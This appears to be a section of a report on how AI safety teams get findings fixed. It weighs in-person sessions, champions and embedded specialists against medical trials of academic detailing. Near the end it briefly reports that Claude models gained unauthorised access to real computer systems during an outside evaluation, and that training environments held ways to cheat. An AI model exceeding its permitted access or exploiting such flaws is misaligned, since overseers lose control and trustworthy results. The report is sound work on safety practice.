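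Even as a mature tool, Facebook's Zoncolan left many bugs for other methods to find. It detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers claiming rewards. Distefano and colleagues also recorded faults that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't, and had counted about 11. An AI safety team could likewise record every problem that a red team or a user finds first. Some of those problems would require repairs to an existing test, and others would require a new test or a person to keep looking.

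## Explaining the material in person

A failing test posted beside an engineer's change works well when she can see the fault and repair it herself. The health insurer's dose advice is harder because the testers only suspect the message-shortening software, the three possible mitigations differ a lot in cost, and the engineer may not know why a double dose of ibuprofen is dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The safety team can send its written finding and wait, or also spend 45 minutes going through it with her and the product manager. The team should write a good document either way, so the choice depends on how much the conversation adds.

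### What AI ethics teams report

Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that some ethics teams gave presentations on fairness metrics, or on well-known ethical failures at technology companies. One interviewee started a workshop programme after deciding "I'm going to just make this my problem right now", and publicised the pilot through personal contacts. Five of the 26 interviewees linked informal conversations and educational events to later productive collaborations.

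These accounts are recollections, and there was no comparison group of product teams that got only a document. People who come to a voluntary workshop on AI ethics may well have cooperated anyway. The same interviewees said that the product teams willing to work with them often had staff with some spare time and a personal interest in ethics or fairness. It is clearer that building relationships took significant time away from measuring and mitigating harms. Engineers and research scientists did this work on top of their formal jobs in teams that had too few managers.

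Google's People + AI Guidebook includes a workshop kit with a guide for facilitators, but Yildirim and colleagues didn't measure whether it improved products. Controlled experiments with AI teams are rare, so all the measured results below come from medicine.

### Visits and documents, each compared with nothing

In an *educational outreach visit*, also called academic detailing, a trained person goes to a doctor's workplace and talks for perhaps 20 minutes about how to treat a condition. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method copies the sales visits of drug companies but replaces the pitch with independent evidence. Like a member of a safety team, the visitor is a specialist without authority over the busy person she wants to persuade.

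*Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, a 2007 review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, includes 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. A typical trial measured how often the professionals did what the visitor recommended. Visits, alone or with other measures, raised this rate by a median of 5.6 percentage points compared with no intervention, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.0 and 9.0 points. Gains in prescribing were consistently small, at about 5 points, while gains in other work, such as offering screening tests, varied much more. The reviewers tested eight possible reasons for the variation, but none convincingly explained it.

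Documents did nearly as well in their own trials. Cochrane's 2020 review, *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, found that they improved practice by a median of 4 points compared with nothing, and the middle half of results fell between 1 and 9. Reading the material on a screen instead of on paper made little or no difference. However, *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, includes one that found printed materials ineffective in changing what primary care doctors knew or did.

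The 1.6-point difference between the medians for visits (5.6) and documents (4) isn't a reliable measure of how much more a visit achieves. The medians come from different trials, about different treatments, and many of the visits came with reminders or other help. Trials that gave one group a visit and the other something to read are better evidence.

### Visits compared with the document itself

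Rome and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of prescribing published between 2007 and 2022 and rated 36 as the least prone to bias. In eight of those, the comparison group received written material or something similar.

| Setting | Comparison group had | Visited group had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 general practices, UK | Posted guidelines on antidepressants | One or two visits from a pharmacist | No difference |
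| 98 practices, Ireland (two trials) | A posted report on each doctor's own prescribing | The report and a 15- to 30-minute visit about it | No significant difference in either trial |
| 38 practices, Portugal | Guidelines on a government website | Three visits of 15 to 20 minutes | No difference |
| 42 nursing homes, US | A posted toolkit, in some homes with reports on their drug use | The toolkit, reports, training and meetings | No significant difference |
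| 21 practices, Ireland | A list of patients with a doubtful prescription | A 30-minute visit and suggested treatments for each patient | 52% of those patients still had a doubtful prescription, against 77% |
| Hospital wards, US | Written guidelines on antibiotics | Pocket guidelines, and feedback from specialists by phone or in person | 78% of initial treatments appropriate, against 58% |
| Surgical units, Australia | Routine training and hospital materials | One 30-minute group session | Use of slow-release opioids after surgery fell by 15%, against 6.4% |

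Five of the eight trials found that the visits added nothing detectable, and three found large gains.

The Portuguese trial is the best documented of the failures. Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, randomised 38 practices with 239 family doctors. The visitors were mostly doctors, trained for the task, and they completed 322 of the 360 planned visits. One recommendation was to prefer omeprazole, a cheap drug for stomach acid, over others of its type. Eighteen months later, omeprazole made up 46% of these prescriptions in the visited group and 47% in the other. Prescribing didn't differ significantly after one or six months either, so the visits had no early effect that later wore off.

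Pinto and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of five points, so it could have missed a gain of one or two. Besides the website, the comparison group had the guidelines in the software that Portuguese doctors use to write prescriptions, and the practices met often to discuss their performance, including prescribing. The visitors therefore had to improve on advice the doctors already had.

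A US trial on sleeping pill prescriptions, also in Rome and colleagues' review, is more direct evidence for the same concern. Some practices got automatic alerts when a doctor prescribed a heavily marketed sleeping pill, and others got the alerts plus a 45-minute group session. Compared with usual care, prescriptions of these pills fell by about a quarter in the practices that got both, and by about as much in those that got only the alerts. If the insurer already posts failing conversations beside each code change, a meeting about every failure may add little.

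The Irish trial with a list of patients is the closest of the eight to a safety finding. The list named particular cases that needed attention, and the visited doctors also got treatment suggestions for each case. The unsuccessful visits were mostly about general guidelines or a doctor's overall prescribing figures. *Is untargeted educational outreach visiting delivered by pharmaceutical advisers effective* (Eccles, Steen and colleagues, 2007) describes a UK trial in which advisers visited practices whether or not they had a prescribing problem, so some doctors may have had nothing to change. These differences suggest that a conversation helps more when it concerns a specific case and a specific remedy. But this explanation was fitted afterwards to a handful of trials, and the Australian session doesn't fit it very well.

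Visits also did better when combined with other measures, such as alerts or feedback reports. In the 36 studies, 68% of outcomes improved significantly with these combinations, compared with 34% for visits alone. The median gains were 5.4 and 1.6 points, although that difference could be due to chance. In one trial in Boston, guideline adherence was 29 points higher among doctors who had a session with an opioid specialist and a nurse to monitor their patients than among doctors who had only an electronic registry. The trial can't separate the specialist's effect from the nurse's, and the nurse may account for most of the difference.

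A safety team should therefore expect a meeting to add little to a general guideline that people already see in their tools, and possibly a lot to a specific finding that needs explanation. The size of the medical effects doesn't transfer to engineering teams, so a gain of five percentage points in correctly treated patients doesn't mean five more fixes per hundred findings. A doctor makes the same choice hundreds of times, usually alone, whereas an engineer may need to make one repair and get three people to agree to it.

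### One person or the whole team

A safety team can talk to the one engineer who owns the faulty part or to everyone who works on the product. Langaas, Salvesen and colleagues (2024), in *Academic Detailing Compared with Group Meetings to Change Drug Prescribing*, compared these approaches with Norwegian general practitioners. They randomly assigned most of the municipalities in one region to individual visits, group meetings or neither. Both kinds of session recommended metformin as the first drug for type 2 diabetes. Over the next year, metformin use rose by 5.9% after individual visits and 4.9% after group meetings, and it didn't change in the control group. The difference between the two formats could easily have been due to chance.

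Group meetings took less of the visitors' time than individual visits but more of the doctors'. The visitors spent about 82 hours on 193 individual visits, not counting travel, and about 45 hours on 58 meetings that reached 261 doctors. But each doctor spent 46 minutes on average in a group meeting, compared with 26 in an individual visit, so the meetings took about 200 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 82 for the visits. An AI company that pays for both sides' time should count both.

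Unexpectedly, insulin use rose by 19% after group meetings but by only 3% after individual visits and 5% in the control group. Langaas and colleagues suggest that doctors who discussed insulin with their colleagues became more confident about starting patients on it and knew whom to ask. They also mention that a change of staff or policy at a local hospital could have caused the increase.

Other comparisons of the two formats conflict. Three such trials in Cochrane's review of outreach visits had mixed results. In Rome and colleagues' review, individual meetings significantly improved 69% of outcomes, compared with 42% for the rest, but the sizes of the changes didn't differ significantly. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, which includes 215 studies, found that larger educational meetings also work, at least compared with doing nothing.

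No format is clearly better, so a safety team can choose one based on what it is explaining. A finding needs to be explained to the few people who will choose and build the fix. A new guideline affects everyone working on the product, and a group discussion lets them learn which colleague to ask about it later.

### Which part of the conversation helps

A conversation could improve on a document in at least four ways, and the trials tell us something about two of them.

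When someone explains findings in person, the recipient can ask questions. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 trials in which someone measured health professionals' work and told them the results. This feedback improved practice by 6.2 points on average, and the gain was larger in trials where the delivery was interactive rather than just a lecture or a text. Those trials also differed in other ways, so interactivity may not explain the larger gain, and the reviewers call for confirmation.

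An agreed next step may also help, since feedback in the same review had larger effects when it came with a plan of action. Drawing up the plan jointly made no significant difference, which slightly weakens the case for letting product teams choose their own fix, though doing so also helps to avoid disputes over ownership. Effects were also larger when a local colleague whom the recipient already knew took part, so the safety team should, if possible, send someone the engineer has worked with.

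A spoken promise is less informative. In *Educational outreach visits to improve venous thromboembolism prevention in hospitalised medical patients*, 15 of 19 doctors verbally committed to giving the recommended treatment against blood clots. The study had no comparison group of doctors who weren't asked to commit, so the promises may have made no difference. None of these trials measured the separate effect of promising in front of colleagues.

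The visitor can learn something too. Norwegian doctors told their visitors that patients prefer pills to injections, and that insulin is harder to monitor than a fixed dose of tablets. An engineer might similarly tell the safety team that its preferred mitigation would break the search feature. The trials measured changes in the doctors, not in the visitors, so they didn't test whether this leads to better advice, though it seems obvious that it should.

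The recipient can also restate the problem, which exposes a misunderstanding while the tester is still in the room. None of the trials tested restatement separately. The closest result comes from *General practitioners' awareness of their own drug prescribing profiles*, in which doctors estimated their own prescribing levels during two rounds of visits. Most practices were more accurate in the second round. Earlier in the project, feedback sent by post had no effect on how much the doctors prescribed, even though local doctors had started the project themselves.

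Even all these elements together don't guarantee a result. In a study by Pinto and colleagues, visitors asked doctors open questions, answered objections, summarised the advice and encouraged them to commit to a change. The visitors reported delivering the full content in 98% of visits, but prescribing did not change.

### A 45-minute session

The following procedure combines the more promising elements with a live demonstration. It has not been tested, but it is a reasonable starting point for explaining a serious finding.

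The product manager responsible for the response should attend, along with the engineer who works on the suspected component and the tester who found the fault. A member of the safety team should lead the session and write the record. At the insurer, a pharmacist should be available for ten minutes to answer questions about doses. Senior managers are better left out unless only they can make the decision, because an engineer is less likely to admit in front of them that she doesn't understand something. Everyone should get the written finding the day before.

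A single live demonstration would probably end in a polite refusal, so the tester should prepare ten different conversations, each stopped just before the question about the dose. The engineer can then send the last message in each. Ten copies of the same conversation would be less reliable because they might all end the same way. A recording of an earlier failure can serve as a backup.

| Minutes | What happens | At the insurer |
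|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The engineer describes how her part works and what she has already noticed | She explains that the software shortens old messages from about turn 18 |
| 5–15 | She reproduces the fault herself | Three of the ten replies recommend a dose |
| 15–22 | The engineer and the product manager each restate the problem, and the tester corrects them | The product manager talks about "attackers", and the tester points out that ordinary members ask these questions |
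| 22–32 | They raise objections and compare mitigations | Restarting the conversation after 15 turns would interrupt members in the middle of a claim |
| 32–40 | They agree on a fix, a person, a date and a retest | The engineer will repeat the rule with every message by Thursday |
| 40–45 | The leader reads the record aloud and people correct it | The engineer adds that she still has to check the logs |

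Asking "Does that make sense?" is a poor substitute for asking the engineer to restate the finding, because almost everyone answers yes. The leader can ask for a restatement without making it sound like an exam by saying, "I've probably explained parts of this badly. How would you describe it to someone on your team?" If the engineer's version leaves out who gets hurt or names the wrong component, the tester can correct it in a minute.

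The leader should put the record in the product team's ticket the same day. It can be short:

> Version 3.2 gave dose advice in 3 of 10 long conversations. We suspect that shortening old messages drops the rule against medical advice, and the engineer will check the logs today. By Thursday, she will set the rule to repeat with every message. The safety team will retest with 150 conversations on Friday. We decided against restarting conversations because it would interrupt claims. If the retest fails, the product manager will decide by Monday whether to block replies that name a dose.

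The real record would include names. The sentence about the rejected option is worth including because it keeps anyone who missed the meeting from proposing that option a month later. If the two sides still disagree about severity after ten minutes, the leader should record both views and use the appeal procedure they agreed on before testing. Further discussion would use up the time they need to choose a fix.

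### How to tell that a session failed

A friendly meeting is weak evidence that the explanation worked, as the Portuguese trial showed. Feedback forms can also mislead. Only slightly more than half of the Norwegian doctors returned theirs, and those who liked the visit may have been more likely to reply.

If nobody has set aside time for the fix within a day or two, the promise was probably just politeness, or the person who made it couldn't keep it. If an owner says "I'll have to check with my director," the wrong person came to the meeting, and the safety team should invite the director next time.

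The fix is the best test of whether people understood. If the engineer delivers a filter that blocks the word "ibuprofen", she has remembered the demonstration but missed the cause. The leader can catch this before she spends a week on it by looking at her planned change on the second day. The leader can also ask an engineer who wasn't there to read the record and say what she would change. If she can't, the record is too vague to be useful once the people at the meeting have moved to other projects.

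When an engineer misses a date, someone should ask why before booking another meeting. The engineer may have found that the logs contradict the suspected cause and need the tester's help. But if they can already explain the fault fully and spent the week on a new feature, they don't need a second explanation.

### Staff time and fading effects

Preparation takes longer than the conversation. In the blood-clot study, a visit took the visitor a median of 92 minutes, 15 of them with the doctor. Adapting the material took 45 minutes, and the visitor typically had to contact the doctor three times to arrange the visit. At that rate, leading a 45-minute session would take about two hours, and the whole session would take about four and a half hours of staff time.

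For a safety team with 60 findings a year, holding a session for each would take about 270 hours. If the sessions got five more findings fixed per hundred, which is only a guess, the company would gain three fixes a year, at about 90 hours each. That much time is worth spending on a fault that could put a member in hospital, but not on a confusing error message. A team could hold sessions only for findings that block a launch and for lesser ones whose cause or remedy is unclear, and send the rest in writing.

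The effect of in-person sessions also depends on how much room there is for improvement. In Nepal, four short monthly sessions raised health workers' adherence to guidelines on childhood diarrhoea by 48.5 points, according to Rome and colleagues, about ten times the usual effect on prescribing. Trials of feedback likewise had larger effects where practice was worse to begin with. A safety team with time for only a few sessions should probably start with the product team furthest from the guideline.

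What people learn can fade. For *Does a Mailed Continuing Education Program Improve Physician Performance?* (1986), Evans, Haynes and colleagues posted material on high blood pressure to primary care doctors. The programme had improved doctors' knowledge in earlier short-term tests, but the trial found no lasting effect on what they knew. The effects of in-person sessions sometimes fade too. After one in Australian nursing homes, the share of residents on antipsychotics was down by 4.6 percentage points at six months, but the improvement had gone by 18 months. A reduction in benzodiazepines, another type of sedative, mostly lasted. Repeating the message may not prevent this fading. In a review of trials, feedback that trial staff delivered repeatedly had smaller effects than feedback they gave once. The reviewers hadn't expected this, and the trials may have differed in other ways.

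The insurer's engineer can forget the whole meeting and the fix will still work, as long as the rule stays in every message and the long-conversation test runs whenever someone changes the software. Guidelines depend much more on people remembering them, and staff who join next year will have missed the workshop. The leader should therefore turn whatever the group decides into a test, a default setting or an example beside the rule. It is harder to prepare for questions that nobody thought to ask at the meeting, which is one argument for having a safety person in the team every day.

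More explanation won't help a team that can't act or doesn't want to, and asking the team to restate the finding usually makes this clear early. If the engineer and the product manager can both describe the fault correctly after 20 minutes but still can't give a date for fixing it, the session leader should stop explaining and ask who could change the schedule. They should use the remaining time to write to that person together.

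## Placing safety staff inside the deployment team

In March, the health insurer's engineer rewrote the software that shortens old messages. Nobody told the safety team because nobody saw the change as a safety matter. A safety specialist at the deployment team's planning meetings might have asked whether the software would preserve the rule against medical advice. The engineer could have checked that afternoon, three months before the red team's report.

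The main reason to place safety staff in a deployment team is that they can ask such questions while a decision is still easy to change. The main argument against it is that a placement takes months or years of a specialist's time, while explaining a finding in person takes a few hours. Most safety teams are also much smaller than the organisation they serve.

### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | A normal week | Access gained | Cost | When it fits |
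|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison | Attends each team's planning meeting, answers questions and chases open findings | Plans and launch dates, but little of the code or daily discussion | About one day a week of a specialist's time per team | Many teams carry moderate risk and can make their own fixes |
| Champion | Does the usual product job, and spends a few hours running safety tests and reading colleagues' changes | Everything the team sees, because the champion belongs to it | A few days of training, then about half a day a week of the product team's time | The problems are familiar, and the champion can ask a specialist about the rest |
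| Fixed-term embedding | Works beside the engineers, reviews their changes and teaches them to run the tests | Code, logs, test systems and informal conversation, for a few months | One full-time specialist | The team faces a risky launch, or lacks a skill that it could learn |
| Permanent embedding | Does the same work and helps to design new features | The same, plus a memory of why the team made earlier decisions | One full-time specialist for as long as the product lasts | The product keeps creating serious new risks |

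Apart from the champion's training, the amounts of time are estimates.

A liaison mostly gains advance notice, which is valuable when some teams keep their launch dates secret. The insurer's liaison would have seen "message handling" in the March plan. But plans rarely list the safety rules a change might break, so the liaison would still have needed to ask about them.

A deployment team can also easily ignore a liaison. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, warn that companies may leave ethicists and social scientists "in an external advisory role without real say". They based this warning on a review of earlier work on AI principles, not a count of cases, but a liaison without agreed powers clearly runs this risk. A liaison needs the named owners, deadlines and right of appeal that the two teams agree on before testing.

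Permanent embedding is the most expensive arrangement, but some practitioners want it in every part of the organization. One interviewee in *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) thought that each "tribe", a group of related software teams, should be self-sufficient and have its own security architects and security operations. This may be possible at a bank with hundreds of security staff, but a company with five AI safety specialists has too few people to do the same.

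### Champions

Software companies have used champions for years, mainly because they have too few security experts. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) surveyed about 180 developers. Only 12% said security experts reviewed their changes, and 69% said developers were responsible for security during code review. 38% said their company or project provided security training. One interviewee said his company didn't have enough experts to check every change, and suggested having them analyse a prototype instead.

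*Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) draws on webinars in which practitioners expect security champions to pass knowledge between colleagues. As developers take over routine testing, the security team does less daily work and more oversight, such as tracking how quickly each team fixes its flaws. In the financial services study, a practitioner who trains champions said the basic course takes only a few days, but learning to talk to the security team in a common language takes much longer.

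These results come from another field and are based on practitioners' descriptions of the role. They show how companies use champions, but not whether teams with a champion release safer software.

An AI champion would be better at noticing some problems than others. At the insurer, an engineer with a few days' training could run the 50 test conversations and spot that a colleague's change affects the system prompt, but she probably wouldn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous for someone with kidney disease. She therefore needs a specialist to call, and preferably other champions to learn from. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues in which practitioners learned responsible AI on the job through mentoring, peer support and groups of people doing similar work.

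The champion's time is hard to protect. Her product manager still assigns and judges her work, so she will tend to lose the half-day for safety in the weeks before a launch, when the team most needs it. Including the time in her formal goals should help. Even then, a champion with no authority over her colleagues may change only her own part of the product. Summarizing earlier research, Ahlawat and colleagues describe privacy and security champions as keen early adopters of new practices, and add that staff without much institutional power often achieve only small or one-off changes.

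### Data scientists who joined the team

*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account in this report of specialists moving into product work, though their purpose was to build AI features rather than make them safer. The study covers two teams at a Norwegian banking and insurance company with about 2,300 employees. From October 2025 to March 2026, the researchers held 18 interviews with 15 people, spent ten days observing each team in its office, and sat in on ten meetings.

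"Team Innovate" was a temporary group of seven people, including two data scientists. "Team Local" was a permanent product team of about ten that maintained the systems insurance staff used to handle cases. Team Innovate was building a model to read documents inside one of these systems, and Team Local would eventually own the model.

The company's data scientists had previously worked outside the software teams as what participants called "internal consultants", but in Team Innovate they were full members. One member said that waiting for other teams to fix things was the "biggest blocker" in a large organisation, and that owning the whole product made the work much easier. Stray and colleagues conclude that the change removed the dependency participants had identified as their main source of delay. They base this conclusion on interviews and observation, not on measurements of delays before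 and after the change.

Sitting together didn't remove every difficulty. Developers considered a task finished once data moved through the system, which was when the data scientists started asking whether 95% accuracy was good enough. Daily contact helped the team handle such differences, but it couldn't resolve the mismatch in programming languages. Eleven of the 15 participants mentioned that the data scientists wrote in Python, while the company's standards for live systems allowed only Java. In one case reviewers rejected a finished Python solution, and someone had to translate the code.

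A safety specialist who joins a deployment team would probably have a different standard for finished work and tools that don't fit the team's systems. An engineer at an insurer may think an assistant is finished when it answers questions about claims, while the specialist will want to know how often it answers badly. If the specialist's test scripts can't run on the team's systems, the engineers will have to rewrite them or leave them unused, so it's worth checking compatibility before the placement starts.

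Relations between the two teams were much worse than those inside Team Innovate. Team Innovate worked on the project full-time, but the project was not on Team Local's roadmap (its plan of upcoming work). A member of Team Local said they might get to spend 10% of their time on AI "if we're lucky". Team Innovate had to wait for Team Local to approve changes to its code, and the wait stopped one member's work entirely until the product manager raised it in a meeting. At a review of the project's progress, members of Team Innovate wrote that the collaboration sometimes "felt a bit like a cold shoulder".

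Team Local had complaints too. Team Innovate connected an AI component to an application that the company's advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions. The product managers had held status meetings roughly every other week, instead of weekly as planned, but the developers had barely spoken to each other. The teams' shared chat channel, shared code workspace and optional workshops weren't enough.

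During the study, Team Local moved closer to Team Innovate, to the floor below, but one of its members noticed no difference: "Whether it's another floor or another city, it's basically the same." Stray and colleagues conclude that people who depend on each other's work need to sit together, and that just being in the same building does little. A member of Team Innovate suggested that everyone share a room on Tuesdays.

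The research ended before the planned handover, so it shows strained preparation rather than a failed transfer. It covers only one company, and the researchers got access through someone in Team Innovate, although they interviewed people on both sides and in management.

A safety team may learn more from the relationship between the two teams than from the success inside one of them. Like Team Innovate, a central safety team often has the expertise and plenty of time for the problem, but the system belongs to people with other plans. Adding more specialists to the safety team wouldn't change that. The closest equivalent to embedded safety staff is a data scientist who joined Team Local as a permanent member during the study. A manager said the company wanted product teams to own their AI solutions from end to end, but it was too early to tell whether the appointment had helped.

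### Ethics staff on product teams

The nearest direct evidence from AI work is one applied scientist's experience in Ahlawat and colleagues' study. The scientist's ethics team had so far done a few trial "deep-dive" engagements inside product teams. The product teams brought the ethics team in at different stages of development, let it see different amounts of their work, and gave it very different resources and priority.

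This variation would make it hard to learn from the placements even if someone had measured the results. If one placement had full access early in development and went well, and another had poor access just before a launch and went badly, nobody could tell whether the timing, the access or the people made the difference. A company that wants to compare placements should keep the starting stage and access as consistent as it can.

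The same scientist also lacked a realistic test interface and had to help with a launch that would go ahead whatever the ethics team found. Ahlawat and colleagues don't link either problem to a particular embedded project, but working closely with product teams evidently doesn't guarantee realistic test access or influence over a launch.

Other interviewees could talk at length about how they embedded with teams, but many knew little about how those teams then made decisions. A specialist can read all of a team's code and still miss the meeting where someone decides to drop a safety fix. Including specialists in that meeting may be more useful than seating them with the team.

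Ethics teams placed inside product or engineering organisations knew more about upcoming products, so they could set their quarterly goals according to risk. The choice of whom to embed also matters. Interviewees said that getting research into a product takes skill in liaison, product strategy and running quick experiments on live systems, which researchers don't necessarily have. An excellent red-teamer who dislikes meetings may be more useful in the central team.

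### Five specialists and 20 teams

Suppose a company has five safety specialists and 20 deployment teams, and everyone works five days a week for 48 weeks a year. The specialists then have 1,200 working days a year between them, an average of 60 per team, which the company can divide in several ways.

| Plan | Teams covered in any week | Days per covered team per year | Time left for other work |
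|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent full-time embedding | 5 | 240, and none for the other 15 teams | None |
| Full-time placements of 12 weeks | 5, changing each quarter | 60, all in one quarter | None |
| One day a week with each team | 20 | 48 | One day a week per specialist |

Each specialist spends one day a week with each of four teams and keeps the fifth day free. This gives the five specialists a combined 240 days a year for retests, new automatic tests, reports and urgent findings. If the safety team has 60 findings a year and each takes half a day to write up, reports will take 30 of those days.

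The drawback is that a specialist with four teams is away from each one four days out of five. If the insurer's engineer had decided on a Wednesday how to shorten messages, and the specialist came on Tuesdays, they would have discussed it six days later or not at all. The specialist should therefore visit on the day the team plans its work. The specialist is in effect a liaison with a regular desk, and is best at catching problems that stay open for at least a week.

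In the table, rotating 12-week placements reach every team within a year, but a specialist who does four in a row has no time for earlier teams' questions or for central work. Three placements a year would be more realistic and would reach 15 teams. The order also matters, because a team that launches in April gains little from a specialist who arrives in October.

A mixture is probably better than any single plan. Two specialists could work full-time in the two riskiest teams. The other three could act as liaisons to four teams each, spending one day a week with each team. Together, the five would cover 14 teams. The remaining six teams would have champions, who could get help from the liaisons on the liaisons' spare days. At half a day a week each, these champions would take three days a week from their product teams. Giving all 20 teams a champion would take ten days a week, the equivalent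 of two full-time employees, although this time wouldn't appear in the safety team's budget.

The company then has to choose the two riskiest teams. According to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, Google doesn't give every service a reliability engineer, a specialist who keeps online services running. Teams should expect to run the software they build, possibly forever, unless it grows large enough to justify help. A Google employee advised companies to make this help "a privilege" rather than a requirement.

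Scarcity is a sound reason to leave some teams without a specialist, but treating a safety placement as a privilege is risky. Help could go to the teams that ask for it, which are often the ones already interested in ethics. The safety team would enjoy working with them but might learn little about more dangerous products elsewhere. Some of the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about instead began by quickly ranking all their company's models by how concerning they looked. They also gave priority to widely used products and to models that fed many later decisions. A small, cooperative team is still a sensible choice for a first placement, as long as the company doesn't leave its specialists there out of habit.

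### A 12-week placement

Safety teams can borrow, with some changes, Google's detailed routine for joining a struggling team. *Embedding an SRE to Recover from Operational Overload* explains how to send one site reliability engineer (SRE) into a team that spends so long on urgent tickets that it can't improve its service. The host is another reliability team, not a product team, and the guide gives advice but no measured results. The problem is similar, though, because an outsider has a few months to change how busy people work before leaving.

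The two sides should begin with a written entry agreement, or the conditions will vary as much as they did for the ethics scientist. The insurer's might read:

> A safety specialist will work full-time with the claims assistant team for 12 weeks, starting before the team finalizes the design of the appointment feature. On the first day she will get access to the code, the logs and a test copy that behaves like the members' version. She will attend planning meetings and launch decision meetings. The team will reserve one engineer day a week for safety fixes. If she finds anything that could block a launch, she will report it to the safety team the same day. The placement ends when the team passes the exit test below, or after 16 weeks at the latest.

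The agreement must also settle who sets the specialist's priorities and judges her work, because a person who spends months with a team can lose the independence to criticise it. If the company can't promise the access or the day of an engineer's time, it's better to find that out before she moves.

**The first two weeks** are for learning. Google recommends sending only one engineer, because two don't necessarily achieve more and may cause trouble if the team becomes defensive. The engineer shadows an on-call shift, finds out which problems cause the most stress, and then looks for "kindling", meaning emergencies that haven't happened yet. Typical signs are a component that only one person understands, a fault everyone ignores because a replacement is supposedly coming, and past changes that the team reversed without finding out why they caused trouble. At the insurer, the specialist might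 spend a day with the staff who read members' complaints, then ask the engineers which parts of the assistant they are afraid to change.

Tact matters at this stage. Team Innovate's members called themselves "tourists" in Team Local's field, presented workshops as requests for help, and shared their plans before building anything. Stray and colleagues think this reduced friction, though it couldn't make up for the lack of time in Team Local's plans. Google similarly advises the newcomer to help the team write its next *postmortem* (a written review of a failure) well and without blaming anyone, rather than go back and correct old ones.

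**From the third week**, the specialist works on real problems with the team. Google's engineers avoid making the repairs themselves, because fixing things for the team teaches it that "making changes is for other people". For each of two or three problems, the newcomer picks a job that one team member can finish, explains how it will solve the problem permanently, and reviews the result. The insurer's specialist might ask an engineer to write the test for long conversations, then review it and explain why 20 turns matter.

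Ahlawat and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that ethics teams have their own engineers, partly because product teams cooperate more readily when they don't have to do the work. Either approach can be right, depending on the obstacle. If a team understands a dangerous fault but has nobody free to fix it before a launch, a borrowed engineer should do it. If the team has time but lacks experience, its own engineer should do the work, or the same fault will return after the specialist leaves. Team Innovate's experience also favors using the team's own engineers, because outsiders' changes can wait a long time for approval.

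The specialist should explain the reason for every objection, even when nobody asks. Being told only not to shorten a message will puzzle the next engineer. If the specialist adds that the message contains the rule against medical advice, she can apply that reason to other messages. Google also recommends asking questions that remind people of the basic aims of their work, such as how a frequently ignored alert affects the service's reliability target.

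Socio-Technical Integration Research, a programme that Erik Fisher led from Arizona State University, used this kind of questioning more extensively in science laboratories. Social scientists and humanities scholars joined the laboratories, typically for about 12 weeks, and regularly discussed current decisions with the researchers. They asked what opportunity the researchers saw, what they were taking into account, what alternatives they had and what might follow. The evidence, mainly case reports of changes in the researchers' thinking and practice, shows that outsiders can influence technical decisions by asking about them, but the people who asked the questions usually also judged the effect. An embedded specialist could still spend ten minutes a week on the four questions, which might well have revealed the problem with shortened messages.

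**The exit test** comes in about the tenth week. Google wants the team to be able to predict, after the embedded engineer has left, what that person would have said about a design or a change. The insurer can test this by having the specialist and two engineers separately write down their concerns about three changes the team is planning. If the engineers miss a serious concern, the specialist knows what to teach in the last fortnight. The team should also fix one finding from the first report and pass the retest without her help.

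A team that keeps failing to use safety findings may lack time or have conflicting goals, and placing safety staff inside it can't change either. If new kinds of risk keep appearing faster than the team can learn about them, it may need a permanent specialist.

Passing the test shows that the team can do the work, but showing that the product became safer requires measurements from before and after the placement. Google's engineers finish by writing a report that explains their main decisions and gives the team tasks for practising what it has learned. They stay available for reviews and watch the team's progress for a few months. The insurer's specialist should keep a few hours a week free to do the same, which is another reason not to schedule placements back to back.

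### Moving product engineers to safety work

A company can also move people in the other direction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an unusually large example in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, because more capable models and heavy internal use of AI agents had left the company more exposed to attack. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

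Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic reports that through this effort it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

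This approach addresses the complaint that product teams have no time for safety work. It also uses engineers who already know the systems better than a small safety team ever could. But if the 150 engineers spent an average of two to three months on the work, which is a guess, it took about 25 to 38 years of engineering time, in addition to delaying features. Few companies will do this without a serious threat and firm support from senior leaders.

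Extra people also don't help with risks that the plan leaves out. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It later disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A large transfer therefore needs someone whose job is to look for risks the plan has missed.

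The same spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn, for about a month and asked the people who had built the environments to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze meant that builders could not use a deadline as their usual excuse. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

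Smaller companies can move one engineer at a time. If a company with 20 deployment teams lent its safety team a different product engineer each quarter, every team would have a turn within five years, or two and a half if it lent two at a time. The safety team would gain someone who can read the product's code, and the engineer would see how testers find faults and what makes a report useful. After returning, she would be an obvious choice for her team's safety champion, because she would already know whom to call about a finding.

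## Keeping embedded staff able to disagree

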